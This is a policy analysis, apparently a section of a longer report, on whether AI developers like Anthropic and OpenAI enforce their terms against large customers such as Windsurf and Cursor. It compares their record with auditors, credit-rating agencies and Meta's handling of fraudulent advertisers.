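Anthropic had a financial incentive to be strict in this dispute. Suppose a programmer pays $200 a month for a subscription and runs an agent all day that would cost $1,000 at API prices. (These figures are invented.) If Anthropic blocks the agent, it either collects more from the same person or frees the computing power for someone else. Blocking the agent also makes Claude Code more attractive, because the subscription still covers Claude Code. The tools were breaking a rule, but a developer that cared only about revenue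 would have enforced that rule too.

Smaller customers have complained of worse treatment. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Anthropic was banning corporate accounts without warning, and asked whether a capacity shortage had made the company hostile to programmers. The bans could have been mistakes by automatic filters or responses to real breaches, but these companies got less notice than Windsurf, which got less than a week.

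### Cursor and the change-of-control clause

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November.

OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause, a contract term that lets one side end the deal if the other is bought. A company normally keeps its contracts when it is bought, so without the clause OpenAI could have had to supply a direct competitor on terms it had negotiated with an independent startup.

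The clause let OpenAI cancel without proving that Cursor had misused its models, and Cursor couldn't keep the contract by fixing a problem, as a customer accused of a breach often can. But the right to cancel lasted only for a limited time after the purchase. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost the right before it learned anything. The time limit therefore gives a developer a reason to send notice early, even if it is undecided.

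OpenAI has not published the clause, but it described the shutoff date as the latest it could choose. That date was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, which would fit a 90-day limit. Cursor had 76 days to prepare after the announcement, more than ten times as long as Windsurf had.

In the meantime, Cursor kept the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones, including Astra. Losing newer models is one step on the scale of enforcement, and it took effect long before the planned cutoff.

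#### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's complaint concerned Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, which also owns xAI and Twitter. OpenAI cited xAI's training of Grok on OpenAI's outputs and accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought it. OpenAI added that xAI imposes similar terms on its own customers, so Musk's companies could hardly call OpenAI's terms unreasonable.

A record like that is relevant evidence, but it concerns other companies in the group. SpaceX had owned Cursor for only two weeks, and OpenAI was predicting a breach.

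The prediction was plausible because, as IDC pointed out, Cursor could produce a large, concentrated stream of OpenAI's answers on writing, debugging and reviewing code. SpaceX could use those answers to train Grok, and answers from a stronger model such as Astra would be more useful. A developer in OpenAI's position could worry about this without disliking Musk.

Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor after 12 November with their own API keys. IDC thought this could make enforcement easier, because OpenAI would have a contract with each programmer and could trace misuse to an account. It would do less to prevent copying, because the answers would still appear inside software that SpaceX owns. OpenAI would be relying on SpaceX not to collect them, although there would presumably be fewer of them.

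#### The replies

Musk responded to the announcement with "I couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, Shah and Kalia reported. But Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, said his company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue.

Nobody has published a better figure than Truell's 5% for OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic, but some programmers on social media found it too low to believe, and Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss. OpenAI's share of spending could also differ from its share of traffic, since a few long tasks on an expensive model can cost more than many short ones on a cheap one.

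Taken at face value, the 5% share makes OpenAI's lost revenue look small. If Cursor spent $2 billion a year on outside models, an illustrative figure that may well be too high, OpenAI's 5% would be $100 million. That is less than a fifth of what each of Anthropic's two largest customers spent in 2025.

Cursor also had less to lose from OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models than it would have had a few months earlier. OpenAI was only one of its suppliers, and Cursor's owner trained its own models. The Next Web noted that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had released Grok 4.5 together in July and offered it on every Cursor plan. By September, according to IDC, the newer Grok 4.6 had gained meaningful use among Cursor's programmers.

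Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic would instead increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

In October, Musk announced that Grok Bot, SpaceX's AI agent for office work, would use Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). If that arrangement went ahead, Anthropic had gone further and was supplying its model for a product that carries a competitor's brand. Sixteen months earlier, Kaplan had thought it odd to sell Claude to a competitor.

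#### After 12 November

OpenAI never cut off Cursor. When the deadline came, it temporarily extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed Cursor to Grok Build that week. The agreement kept OpenAI's existing models in the tool and added the ones OpenAI had withheld, including Astra.

OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on how SpaceX could use OpenAI's models and their outputs. It also credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Neither company described the protections in detail, and Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that they did not disclose the financial terms either.

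In August OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, but 96 days later it was willing to supply its best models. The August reason could still have been true. Suppose OpenAI earned $100 million a year from Cursor and saw a 10% chance that SpaceX would train Grok on its models' answers, costing OpenAI $2 billion in sales. The expected loss would be $200 million, so OpenAI should stop supplying Cursor. If new technical controls reduced the chance to 2%, the expected loss would be $40 million, and OpenAI should keep supplying it.

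But OpenAI would also have reason to stay if the controls changed nothing and SpaceX agreed to pay $250 million a year. An outsider who sees only the reversal can't tell whether the agreement is a success for enforcement or an ordinary commercial settlement. It would help to know whether OpenAI can inspect how SpaceX handles its answers, and what happens if SpaceX breaks the new terms.

In either case, the clause set a date after which SpaceX would lose something, which got SpaceX to negotiate without OpenAI having to sue or prove a breach. Without such a clause, a developer might have had to either accept the new owner or accuse Cursor of something it hadn't done.

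### The disputes compared

The revenue column contains estimates, because none of the companies has published what these accounts were worth. Windsurf's $100 million was its own revenue, not its spending on Claude. If Windsurf had spent all of it on Claude, it would have accounted for about 2.5% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at roughly $4 billion a year in mid-2025. The share could have been higher, since a startup can spend more on models than it takes in, but Windsurf also bought models from other developers.

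| Dispute | Developer's stated reason | Revenue at stake | Rivalry | Evidence of misuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Reported sale to OpenAI; limited computing power | Probably no more than 2% or 3% of Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI was expected to become the owner; Windsurf also competed with Claude Code | None alleged | Direct access returned in about six weeks, after the sale to OpenAI failed |
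| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI's staff used Claude Code in breach of the terms | Not published, probably very small | Direct | Anthropic alleged a breach by the customer itself | Access remained for benchmarking and safety tests |
| Anthropic and tools using Claude subscriptions, 2026 | Breach of the terms; subscriptions priced for other uses | Flat fees from many individuals; Anthropic could gain by acting | The tools competed with Claude Code | Use of subscriptions in ways the terms forbade | Users could pay by usage instead |
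| OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026 | Past breaches by Musk's companies | About 5% of Cursor's traffic; share of OpenAI's revenue not published | SpaceX trains Grok; Cursor also competed with Codex | None alleged against Cursor; earlier breaches by sister companies | OpenAI withheld new models, then signed a new agreement |

### Large customers or only rivals

OpenAI announced that it would drop Cursor, one of the best-known coding tools, after nearly four years of working together. This is weak evidence that developers will police large customers, because Cursor may have been a small account for OpenAI. Cursor was worth $60 billion to its owner, SpaceX, but OpenAI may have carried only a twentieth of Cursor's traffic. OpenAI might be less willing to give up a customer that supplied a tenth of its revenue.

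Two comparisons come closer to testing the effect of dependence. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had Cursor as a customer, and Cursor had a new owner. OpenAI, which apparently did little business with Cursor, gave notice, while Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity. Cursor may have been one of the two customers that each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so Anthropic probably had much more to lose.

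The other comparison is between two customers of the same developer, Anthropic. It withdrew most of its supply from Windsurf when a competitor was expected to buy the company, but kept supplying Cursor, a much larger account, when a competitor bought it.

Both comparisons fit the argument that dependence makes developers lenient, but other factors could also explain them. OpenAI had a history of broken contracts and a lawsuit with Musk, while Anthropic had no such dispute and needed SpaceX's chips. If that need explains Anthropic's decision, as IDC suggested, Anthropic was protecting a supplier more than a customer. Chips were scarce both in 2025, when Windsurf was using them, and in 2026, when SpaceX was supplying them.

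The comparisons also concern a decision about whether to do business with a rival. Anthropic had no misconduct by Cursor to overlook, so their continued business was not a case of leniency. It shows at most that a large account or a valuable supplier can outweigh the risk of helping a competitor.

There is better support for the claim that developers drop only rivals. Every dispute in the table involves a competitor or a customer that a competitor was about to acquire. Windsurf's case is about as close to an experiment as these disputes get, because it lost Claude when the rivalry arose and got it back when the rivalry ended, while its users and product stayed largely the same.

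But a coding tool can compete with a developer's own and still keep access to that developer's models. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin all competed with Claude Code in 2025, and Anthropic gave all of them Claude 4 on launch day. By December 2026, programmers on paid plans for Grok Build, another developer's coding tool, could switch between Grok and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* (2026).

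In the disputes, unlike in these quieter relationships, the developer could bear the loss. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude through Cursor or their own keys. OpenAI's engineers were a trivial account for Anthropic, the subscription tools were costing Anthropic money, and OpenAI's models made up only a small part of Cursor's use. So developers seem to drop rivals whose business they can do without. That conclusion is tentative, because it rests on four disputes and two companies, and a personal feud was central to the most important dispute.

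The known disputes also overrepresent severe and visible measures, which are more likely to become public. Windsurf had to tell its users why Claude had disappeared, and OpenAI had to warn programmers who relied on its models in Cursor. A coding tool that received a warning or a lower request limit would have no reason to announce it. The known disputes probably overrepresent customers who felt wronged too, since a customer caught selling access to criminals would be less inclined to complain in public.

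### No known case of misuse by a large tool's users

No developer is publicly known to have cut off a large coding tool because of what its users did with the model. Nobody alleged that Windsurf's users were writing ransomware or that Cursor had ignored reports of break-ins. The breaches that developers did allege were by a competitor's own staff, the customer's sister companies, or tools that avoided API prices.

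Anthropic let Windsurf's users continue with their own API keys, and OpenAI planned to do the same for Cursor's. This also suggests that the companies were trying to change who controlled access, and that the programmers were mostly not their target. A developer worried about a few criminals might still prefer direct accounts, which are easier to monitor. But a developer that thought a tool had attracted many dangerous users would be unlikely to invite all of them to sign up the same week without further checks.

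OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra comes closest to an exception. In its post, alongside the remark about accountability, OpenAI refers readers to its work on Astra's critical abilities in cybersecurity. Such abilities are a natural concern in a coding tool with many users. But OpenAI was describing a future risk under an owner it distrusted, and it gave no example of a Cursor user who had done harm.

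None of the public disputes shows a developer giving up a large account because of harm to third parties. Perhaps no large coding tool has tolerated serious misuse for long enough to deserve a cutoff. Developers may also have found such misuse and only issued a private warning, or missed it because the tool held the records that would have revealed it. We can't tell from news reports which explanation is right, since none of them would have led to a public dispute.

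## What the enforcement record shows

Most enforcement never becomes a public dispute, but in its October prospectus, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers it had found breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. The journalist van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, quoted the passage on the day of the filing and calculated that these customers had paid at least $814 million. His figure covers only the first half of the year because the filing left out third-quarter revenue. A week later, EconoTimes reported nine-month revenue of $33.242 billion, which puts Anthropic's estimate at about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, between a third and a half of its total revenue in 2025.

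### Money earned before Anthropic acted

The estimate covers what these customers paid before Anthropic restricted or ended their access, not the revenue Anthropic gave up by doing so. Suppose a customer that spends $1 million a month starts reselling Claude without permission in January, and Anthropic closes the account at the end of June. The estimate would include the $6 million paid by then, but not the $3 million the customer would have paid from July through September. If Anthropic had closed the account at the end of January, the estimate would include only $1 million.

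A low figure could therefore mean that a developer acts quickly, that its customers behave well, or that it rarely investigates, since a developer that never investigated anyone would report zero. Anthropic investigated and found breaches by customers who had already paid it roughly $2 billion.

Some of these breaches, such as unauthorised resale, may have hurt nobody outside Anthropic. The estimate also appears to include everything these customers paid, even for legitimate work. If Anthropic restricted a coding tool because a few of its users wrote malware, the total could include everything the tool's developer had paid until then.

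Anthropic's estimate leaves out revenue from rule-breakers it hasn't found. According to EconoTimes, the company said the estimate may change as its monitoring improves, and that some customers get around its safeguards or return through replacement accounts.

### Stricter enforcement in August and September

In August and September 2026, Anthropic expanded its systems for finding customers who break its rules and restricting them. It expects these customers' share of its revenue to shrink, and it warned investors that this could slow its growth, without saying when or by how much.

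If these customers also supplied 5% to 7% of third-quarter revenue, they paid between $850 million and $1.2 billion that quarter. Waiting a week to act against all of them would have preserved $65 million to $91 million in revenue. Losing all their revenue would have cut the quarter's growth from 47% to between 36% and 39%, a drop investors would have noticed.

Enforcement can't explain much of the slowdown that had already happened. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth fell to 47% from about 144% the quarter before. To keep growing at 144%, Anthropic would have needed another $11 billion in third-quarter revenue. The revenue in question is at most about a tenth of that.

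Stricter enforcement also cost Anthropic unusually little that summer, because it was buying short-term computing at a premium and each customer it suspended reduced the amount it had to buy. This fits the prediction that developers enforce more when chips are scarce. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so leaving known breaches alone became riskier. The shortage may pass once Anthropic's long-term capacity arrives, but the legal pressure will probably last longer because a listed company has to keep reporting to its investors.

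### Whether large customers were among them

Anthropic didn't name the customers in the estimate or say how many there were. One average-sized customer among the top five would account for the whole 5%, and so would roughly nine million people who each paid about $20 a month for nine months.

The second extreme is hard to believe. By Sacra's figures, customers that spent less than $100,000 in the year to September supplied about 26% of Anthropic's revenue. If every rule-breaker was that small, rule-breakers supplied between 19% and 27% of the revenue from small customers. (These percentages are approximate because the periods differ by three months.) Such a high share suggests that at least some of the rule-breakers were larger, although a business that resells Claude in a forbidden country can split its spending among many small accounts.

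If rule-breaking were equally common, by revenue, among customers of every size, those above $100,000 would account for $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion of the total. Most of them would still be far smaller than Cursor or GitHub.

Anthropic seems unlikely to have suspended any of its five largest customers outright. A suspended coding tool would have had to explain to its users why Claude had gone, as Windsurf did. Van Ess also searched the prospectus for dated examples of past problems, and listed a Chinese espionage campaign, a service outage, the June withdrawal of two models and an inquiry by the US consumer-protection regulator, but no suspension of a large customer. Milder steps could still have stayed private.

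### Millions of banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans, on a web page called the Transparency Hub. It released the figures for the second half of 2025 in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and those for the first half of 2026 in July (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages in the table are calculated from its rounded counts.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
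|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day, before the expansion that Anthropic described to investors. Overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Either way, critics of the developers' power can point to 42,000 accounts whose bans Anthropic overturned.

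These figures show almost nothing about large customers. If Anthropic had banned all of the roughly 250 customers that Rijo counted as paying more than $10 million a year, it would have lost a large part of its revenue, but the published count would still have rounded to 11.4 million.

The estimated revenue doesn't match the number of banned accounts very well either. The first half's share, $814 million to $1.14 billion, averages $71 to $100 per account across 11.4 million bans. Many of those accounts were probably free and created in bulk, so most of the money must have come from a much smaller group. Some may also have come from customers that Anthropic restricted but never banned.

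Anthropic says it may issue warnings and suspensions, among other steps, but it doesn't publish how many it issues. These are the steps it would be most likely to take with a large intermediary. Large customers are probably missing from the appeals too, since a company that spends $50 million a year can presumably call someone at Anthropic instead of filing an appeal.

Anthropic publishes more detail about the services it runs itself. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse and exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases, and it says the detection behind them covers its "first-party services". European law also requires it to report on moderation and complaints, but only for certain features of its own Claude.ai app. Readers can therefore learn a fair amount about how Anthropic treats individual users of its app, but very little about how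 it treats a company that resells Claude to thousands of people.

### Networks of false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 false accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It attributed about 13 million of the accounts' 16 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax.

The three companies' networks had 24,000 accounts in total, with an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so none of the accounts needed to look like a large customer. Anthropic regarded the campaigns as a serious threat, but these accounts would make up only 0.2% of the bans in the first half of 2026. Counting banned accounts therefore understates campaigns in which a few companies use many accounts.

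The campaigns also brought in little revenue. Even at $10 per exchange, a generous estimate, 16 million exchanges would have brought in $160 million, less than a tenth of the lower end of the prospectus estimate. Most of the revenue from rule-breakers must have come from somewhere else, and Anthropic gave up little by closing accounts that were helping its competitors.

### What other developers publish

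OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly report enforcement as individual cases. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence campaigns and scams. Google's security researchers have described how government-backed hackers used Gemini. A network can have anywhere from a few accounts to thousands, so adding up these cases wouldn't show how the companies treat customers of different sizes.

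In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's models in Azure. The paying customers were the victims, so Microsoft protected its revenue by enforcing its rules. People who expect leniency are worried about the opposite situation, where enforcing the rules would reduce revenue.

None of the other three companies, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, is known to have published an estimate like Anthropic's. That doesn't make Anthropic the worst offender, because it had a particular reason to disclose the figure: it was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI, which is privately held, didn't have that reason. For Google and Microsoft, revenue from customers who misuse AI models could be too small a share of total sales to matter to investors.

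### The Pentagon dispute

The clearest case of a developer holding to its limits against a powerful customer is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million over two years. It later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused two: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved in the decision.

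Anthropic thought that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. The department replied that the law already governed these uses, and that a supplier should not set limits on military operations. The department's position is close to Wang's argument that the organisation deploying a model should have the final say.

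Since late 2024, the data-analysis company Palantir had offered Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on its own platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Some military requests therefore reached the model through two other companies that also wanted to keep the government's business.

In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, Business Standard reported. The designation restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department, so the government could hurt Anthropic's sales to companies that were not involved in the dispute. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within about a day.

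#### What it cost

The contract itself was a small loss, worth at most $100 million a year, or a little over 1% of what Anthropic was earning at the end of 2025. Retaliation was the larger danger. Anthropic told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In the earlier inequality, R was at most $100 million and T might have been at least twenty times as large.

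The actual loss is hard to find in the accounts. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, just after the dispute. It might have grown faster without the label, and the prospectus that Reuters saw in the autumn warned that the company "may experience material revenue losses". But Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that the standoff also won over AI safety advocates and critics of Trump, and that the resulting spike in use briefly took Claude to the top of the US App Store.

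Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the label. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different law.

#### Whether it counts as enforcement

Anthropic refused to loosen the rules in advance, and the department then ended the relationship. Anthropic had not caught the department breaking a rule. Refusing a new demand may be easier than suspending a customer over something its users did, because the developer doesn't have to investigate anything or prove its case.

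Still, those who expect developers to stand up to large customers can reasonably cite the dispute. Anthropic risked losing far more than the contract, and its refusal, unlike the cutoffs of coding tools, did not stand to weaken a competitor. People who expect leniency can reply that the department supplied little of Anthropic's revenue, and that giving way might have driven away employees and admirers. Both replies are fair, but nobody could have known in February that a quarter of 144% growth would follow the refusal.

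Anthropic's ownership may make another expensive refusal easier. Under the structure Anthropic plans for its share sale, its co-founders will control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. Shareholders who disliked a refusal could sell their shares but couldn't easily replace the people who made it. The same structure would also protect managers who were lenient.

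### The missing breakdown by customer size

People who expect leniency toward large customers can say that Anthropic earned about $2 billion from rule-breakers and hasn't identified a large customer it punished. Others can answer that it stepped up enforcement just before a share sale, when slower growth would be especially unwelcome. Neither side can show that Anthropic treats a large customer differently from a small one that has done the same thing.

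Anthropic would have to divide its enforcement figures by customer size to show whether it treats large customers differently. It already groups customers by whether they spend more than $100,000, $1 million or $10 million a year. For each group, it could publish how many customers it found in breach, what it did about them and how long it took, without naming anyone.

Even a few cases involving large customers could help show whether a developer treats them differently. Suppose Anthropic suspends 90% of small customers that commit a certain kind of breach, and finds four large customers committing the same kind. If it treated large and small customers alike, the chance of it suspending at most one of the four would be about 0.4%, so that result would be strong evidence of different treatment. Suspending three of the four would not show different treatment, because equal treatment would produce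 three or fewer suspensions about a third of the time.

A difference in suspensions could also have a cause unrelated to revenue. The company behind a large coding tool can find the responsible user and close that account, while a small customer may itself be the offender. The comparison would be fairer if Anthropic separated breaches by customers from breaches by their users, and recorded whether the misuse continued after a warning. If the misuse continued at large customers and Anthropic only sent more warnings, that would be hard to explain except by the revenue those customers bring in.

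## Whether gatekeepers in other industries favour large clients

AI developers publish too little to show whether they treat large customers differently. But auditors, credit-rating agencies and advertising platforms also have to police customers who pay them, and outsiders have compared how large and small clients fare in those industries.

### Auditors

A company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and investors rely on the result. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gave the standard reason why this needn't make auditors lenient. An existing client is more profitable than a new one, because the auditor has already learned the business and the client would find it costly to switch auditors. If investors discover that the auditor was lenient with one client, the auditor could lose those profits on all the others.

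Suppose an auditor has three equally profitable clients and would lose two of them if it were caught favouring the third. Favouring that client pays unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. For an auditor with 101 such clients, the threshold is 1%. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms can be expected to be more independent.

This argument applies only partly to AI developers. An auditor sells credibility, so a scandal ruins its product. Programmers pay for Claude because it writes good code, and most would probably keep paying if they learned that Anthropic had been lenient with another customer.

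*Does Size Matter* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) looked for favouritism in the local offices of the largest accounting firms. An office that loses its biggest client may have to lay off staff and cut its partners' pay, even if the loss barely affects the firm as a whole. The data covered 6,747 US companies in the 1996 financial year, and the letterhead on each audit report showed which of 499 offices had done the work.

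One test covered the 2,439 companies that had made a loss or spent more cash on their operations than they took in. Auditors gave 224 of them (9.2%) a going-concern warning, a public statement of serious doubt that the company will survive another year. Companies that receive a warning often change auditors, which gives an office a reason to avoid warning its big clients. After allowing for financial health, earlier warnings and overall company size, Reynolds and Francis found that clients with a larger share of their office's business were slightly more likely to be warned. They estimated that an extra ten percentage points of share raised the odds by about 13%. The evidence is borderline, since a result this strong would turn up about 6% of the time if share made no difference.

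The other test used 4,952 companies and looked at accruals, which record money a company has earned or owes before it changes hands. Managers can use them to make profits look better. When a client's share was ten points higher, its unexplained accruals were smaller by about 0.4% of its assets, against an average of 8.7%. This effect is also small, but much less likely to be due to chance. Reynolds and Francis thought auditors were stricter with large clients because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation. If shareholders sued over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value, the claim would exceed any accounting firm's yearly worldwide revenue.

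The study's measure of client size has a weakness. Without data on fees, it estimated each client's share of an office's business from the logarithm of the client's sales, which shrinks the differences between clients. A client with $10 billion in sales counts only 1.4 times as much as one with $100 million. A client's measured share therefore depends mostly on how many other clients its office has, and even a very large client has a small share in an office with many clients. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* later found that larger offices were stricter. That fits DeAngelo, but it is hard to reconcile with auditors being stricter on clients with a large measured share, since those clients are mostly in small offices. The study is decent evidence that auditors don't generally go easy on important clients, and weaker evidence that they are harder on them.

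Francis sent the paper to the US securities regulator in September 2000, while the regulator was considering whether to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. Fifteen months later the energy company Enron went bankrupt, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, became the usual counterexample. Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. The $52 million was only about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office.

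In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. DeAngelo was right that an auditor could lose all its other clients because of one, but that risk didn't deter the Houston office, which audited Enron. Reynolds and Francis had mentioned a possible reason in a footnote: a local office keeps most of the benefit of pleasing a client, while a scandal harms the whole firm. An AI developer's sales staff could be in a similar position if most of their commission came from one customer, such as the maker of a coding tool.

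An average over thousands of companies can be accurate despite a case like Enron, but it wouldn't reveal a dozen similar cases. With AI, a dozen bad cases could do most of the harm.

### Credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each pool into slices, called tranches, some of which took losses before others. Agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated the tranches, with AAA as the safest grade. The bank that issued the securities chose the agencies and usually paid them only if they issued the rating. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could hire another.

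*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage securities from large issuers with similar ones from small issuers. On securities sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher interest from large issuers, even on AAA tranches. The interest should have been about the same if the ratings meant the same thing for both. Investors apparently suspected that a large issuer's AAA was worth less, and the prices of large issuers' securities did later fall further than those of small issuers.

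This evidence is indirect, because large issuers' mortgages may have been worse in ways that investors could see but the researchers could not. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, largely avoided this problem by comparing how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than Fitch between 1999 and 2011, but the quality of its deals should have affected both agencies' ratings.

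Efing and Hau's main sample had 672 deals, 620 of them European, from 157 issuers. Counting each agency's rating of each deal separately gave 1,404 observations. To get one score per deal, they converted every tranche's rating into the extra interest that investors typically demanded at that grade, and averaged the results. A lower score means a better rating. They then measured how much business the issuer gave the agency in the six months before and after the deal, and allowed for late payments on the underlying loans, insurance and other signs of risk.

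Rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Efing and Hau estimate that ratings were 41% better for issuers with one standard deviation more business, or about four times as much. This figure comes from an approximation that overstates large changes, and the exact calculation gives about 34%. The average deal's score was 10 basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point of interest, so the favour was worth three or four basis points, or roughly $350,000 a year on a $1 billion deal if investors took the ratings at face value.

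Efing and Hau also found, in a simpler comparison, that Moody's rated an average of 74% of a deal AAA when the issuer was among its top 10% of clients, against 67% across all issuers. Yet in the deals with loan data, more of the top clients' borrowers were behind on their payments.

An issuer might also have moved its business to whichever agency already rated it generously. Lenient agencies would then have attracted customers without favouring any particular client. Efing and Hau can't fully separate this from deliberate favours. Either way, the issuer's freedom to choose its rating agency would have pushed ratings up.

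In its lawsuit against S&P, the US Justice Department cited a 2004 memorandum that gave client relationship managers a role in discussing how the agency rated securities. Anthropic sends questions about zero data retention to its sales team, which is faintly similar, but nobody has reported that its salespeople take part in decisions about breaches.

### Meta's advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to police the advertisers who pay it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints reports from November and December 2025 based on internal Meta documents that show the company explicitly weighing enforcement against revenue.

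In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but wouldn't give a corrected one. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from rule-breakers may also include revenue from legitimate customers.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software was less certain but still suspected fraud, Meta charged the advertiser higher prices to discourage it. Stone said that tests of the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But Meta also earned more from each suspicious ad it ran.

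According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was told not to take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A budget like this favours large customers even if nobody intends it to. Anthropic is not reported to have such a limit, but if it had set the same one for the first nine months of 2026, its enforcement staff could have given up about $50 million in revenue. Its five largest customers brought in an average of $1.7 billion each in that period, so suspending any of them for more than eight or nine days would have exceeded the limit.

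According to the documents, Meta also treated advertisers differently by size. It would block a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud only after at least eight flags, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access. This is not conclusive evidence of favouritism, because an account that runs 100 times as many ads will collect about 800 flags in the time that an equally dishonest small one collects eight. A fair comparison would use the share of each account's ads that broke the rules.

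Meta's dealings with Chinese advertisers are better evidence, because staff gave revenue as the reason for treating large agencies leniently. Meta sold most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, paid them a commission of about 10%, and let them share accounts with smaller agencies whose customers it didn't know. When its software flagged an ad from one of the large agencies, the ad often stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days, long enough for a scam to reach its victims.

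In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with these protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, and another said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and first checked that colleagues in charge of growth didn't object. Stone replied that the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

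Meta could enforce its rules when it chose to. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. A document linked the pause in the team's work to "follow-up from Zuck", meaning the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Responding to a later Reuters report, Stone said users' reports of scams had halved in a year (Carrier Management, 2025).

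Most of the fraud came from small and medium-sized businesses that the agencies had recruited, not from Meta's largest advertisers. The Chinese retailers Shein and Temu spent a combined $17 million a day, and the documents did not treat them as a source of fraud. Beijing Tengze, one of Meta's top 200 advertisers, was an exception. More than half of its ads broke the rules on deception, and Meta at first only charged it higher prices, though it later cut ties. So Meta was lenient even though it could easily have survived losing any one advertiser that broke its rules. The combined revenue from these advertisers mattered, and much of it came through a few intermediaries.

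### When client size matters

A large client's share of revenue can't explain favouritism by itself. Auditors with important clients were not more lenient on average, and Meta was lenient without depending on any single rule-breaker. The industries also differed in how easily outsiders could see the harm, how soon they discovered it, where else clients could go and who paid for the damage.

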